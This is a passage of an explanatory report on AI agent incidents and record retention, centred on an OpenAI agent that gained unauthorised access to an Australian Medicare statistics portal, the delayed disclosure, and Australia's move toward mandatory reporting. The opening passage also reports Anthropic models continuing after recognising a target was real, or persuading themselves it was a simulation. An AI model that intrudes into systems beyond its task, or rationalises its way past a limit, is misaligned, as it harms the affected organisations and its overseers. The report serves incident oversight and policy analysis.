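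Anthropic used the transcripts to compare how the models behaved. One continued after recognising that its target was real, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Anthropic wrote the July account itself, though it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

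### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not detect the access. OpenAI had the agent's record of the task and Services Australia had its server records, but nobody at either organisation connected the two until September.

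Investigators must use one time zone, because the date of an event can depend on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC on 18 June. An investigator who took the UTC date and searched local-time logs for 18 June would have looked at the wrong day.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, 55 days after the access, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, when it emailed an address the agency uses for security tips from the public.

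The agency then added its own delays. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. These times come from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, released to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Without those messages, outsiders could not have told how much of the delay was OpenAI's and how much was the government's.

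OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted more facts before contacting those affected. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he accepted that OpenAI should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

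OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's records showed only what its agent had sent and received, so the agency needed its own logs to check that account. On 18 September, its staff were still reviewing them to confirm that the activity was limited to what OpenAI had reported. By then three months had passed, so an agency that deleted its server logs after 60 days could not have checked OpenAI's account.

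Nobody outside the government can yet tell why the agency missed the access in June. The server may not have recorded enough, or it may have recorded the activity without anyone looking at the records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that investigators would examine this question, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In November, the government published its review's recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

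### Would longer retention have helped?

The delays in these incidents had different causes, and keeping records longer would have addressed few of them.

| Failure | Examples | Would longer retention have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Activity that no system captured | No. It helps only if a record once existed and someone deleted it |
| A record nobody read | Anthropic's test runs before 23 July, and OpenAI's record of the Medicare access until August | No. Both companies still had the records |
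| A record that staff read but did not act on or disclose | OpenAI's alert of 27 June, and its Medicare findings between 12 August and 10 September | No. Staff already had the information |

It is hard to tell why some activity is missing from METR's data. Some of it may never have been logged, and OpenAI may have had other parts that it did not find or supply. Tesla's crash data in the Benavides case raised a similar problem, because the company had the file but reported that it did not.

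Shorter retention could have concealed two of the incidents, although longer retention would not have shortened the known delays. If Anthropic had deleted its runs after 60 days, the April evidence would have been gone before the search began. If OpenAI had kept records for only 30 days, it would have deleted the record of the Medicare task in July. A six-month period, like the EU AI Act's minimum for logs, would have covered both searches.

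The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Under a six-month retention limit, more than four months of those records would have been deleted by the October hearing.

These three incidents came to light through surviving records, so they cannot show how often early deletion hides a breach. A company that deleted its records after 30 days might have had a similar incident and never found out. The cases are good evidence that organisations leave records unread, but they give little reason to think that retention periods are generally long enough.

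Reviewing an archive can cost far more than storing it. Information Age reports that, the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI put the cost of using AI to review about 50 petabytes of data at more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. At an illustrative €20 per terabyte per month, storing that much data would cost €1 million a month. Checking for a few serious events as each test runs should cost much less than searching years of transcripts after an incident, but a narrow check can miss behaviour that nobody expected.

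### Australia's response

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident. The third, which covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese went further and promised that reporting would be compulsory. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he also announced a regulator that could evaluate AI models and impose significant penalties.

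The Australian government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so no duty to log or report such incidents has yet taken effect under it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

National standards due by the end of 2026 are meant to specify how companies should report incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The time limit for reporting is still unclear. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to report before an investigation is complete. The government will also consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent serious misconduct by AI. Police have not investigated the Medicare incident because nobody formally reported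 a crime.

The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it begins. If it begins when a company discovers a breach, a 72-hour limit would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Services Australia. It would not have shortened the previous 55 days, because OpenAI did not yet know what its own record contained. Shortening that period would require a duty to monitor the logs as well as to report what staff find in them.
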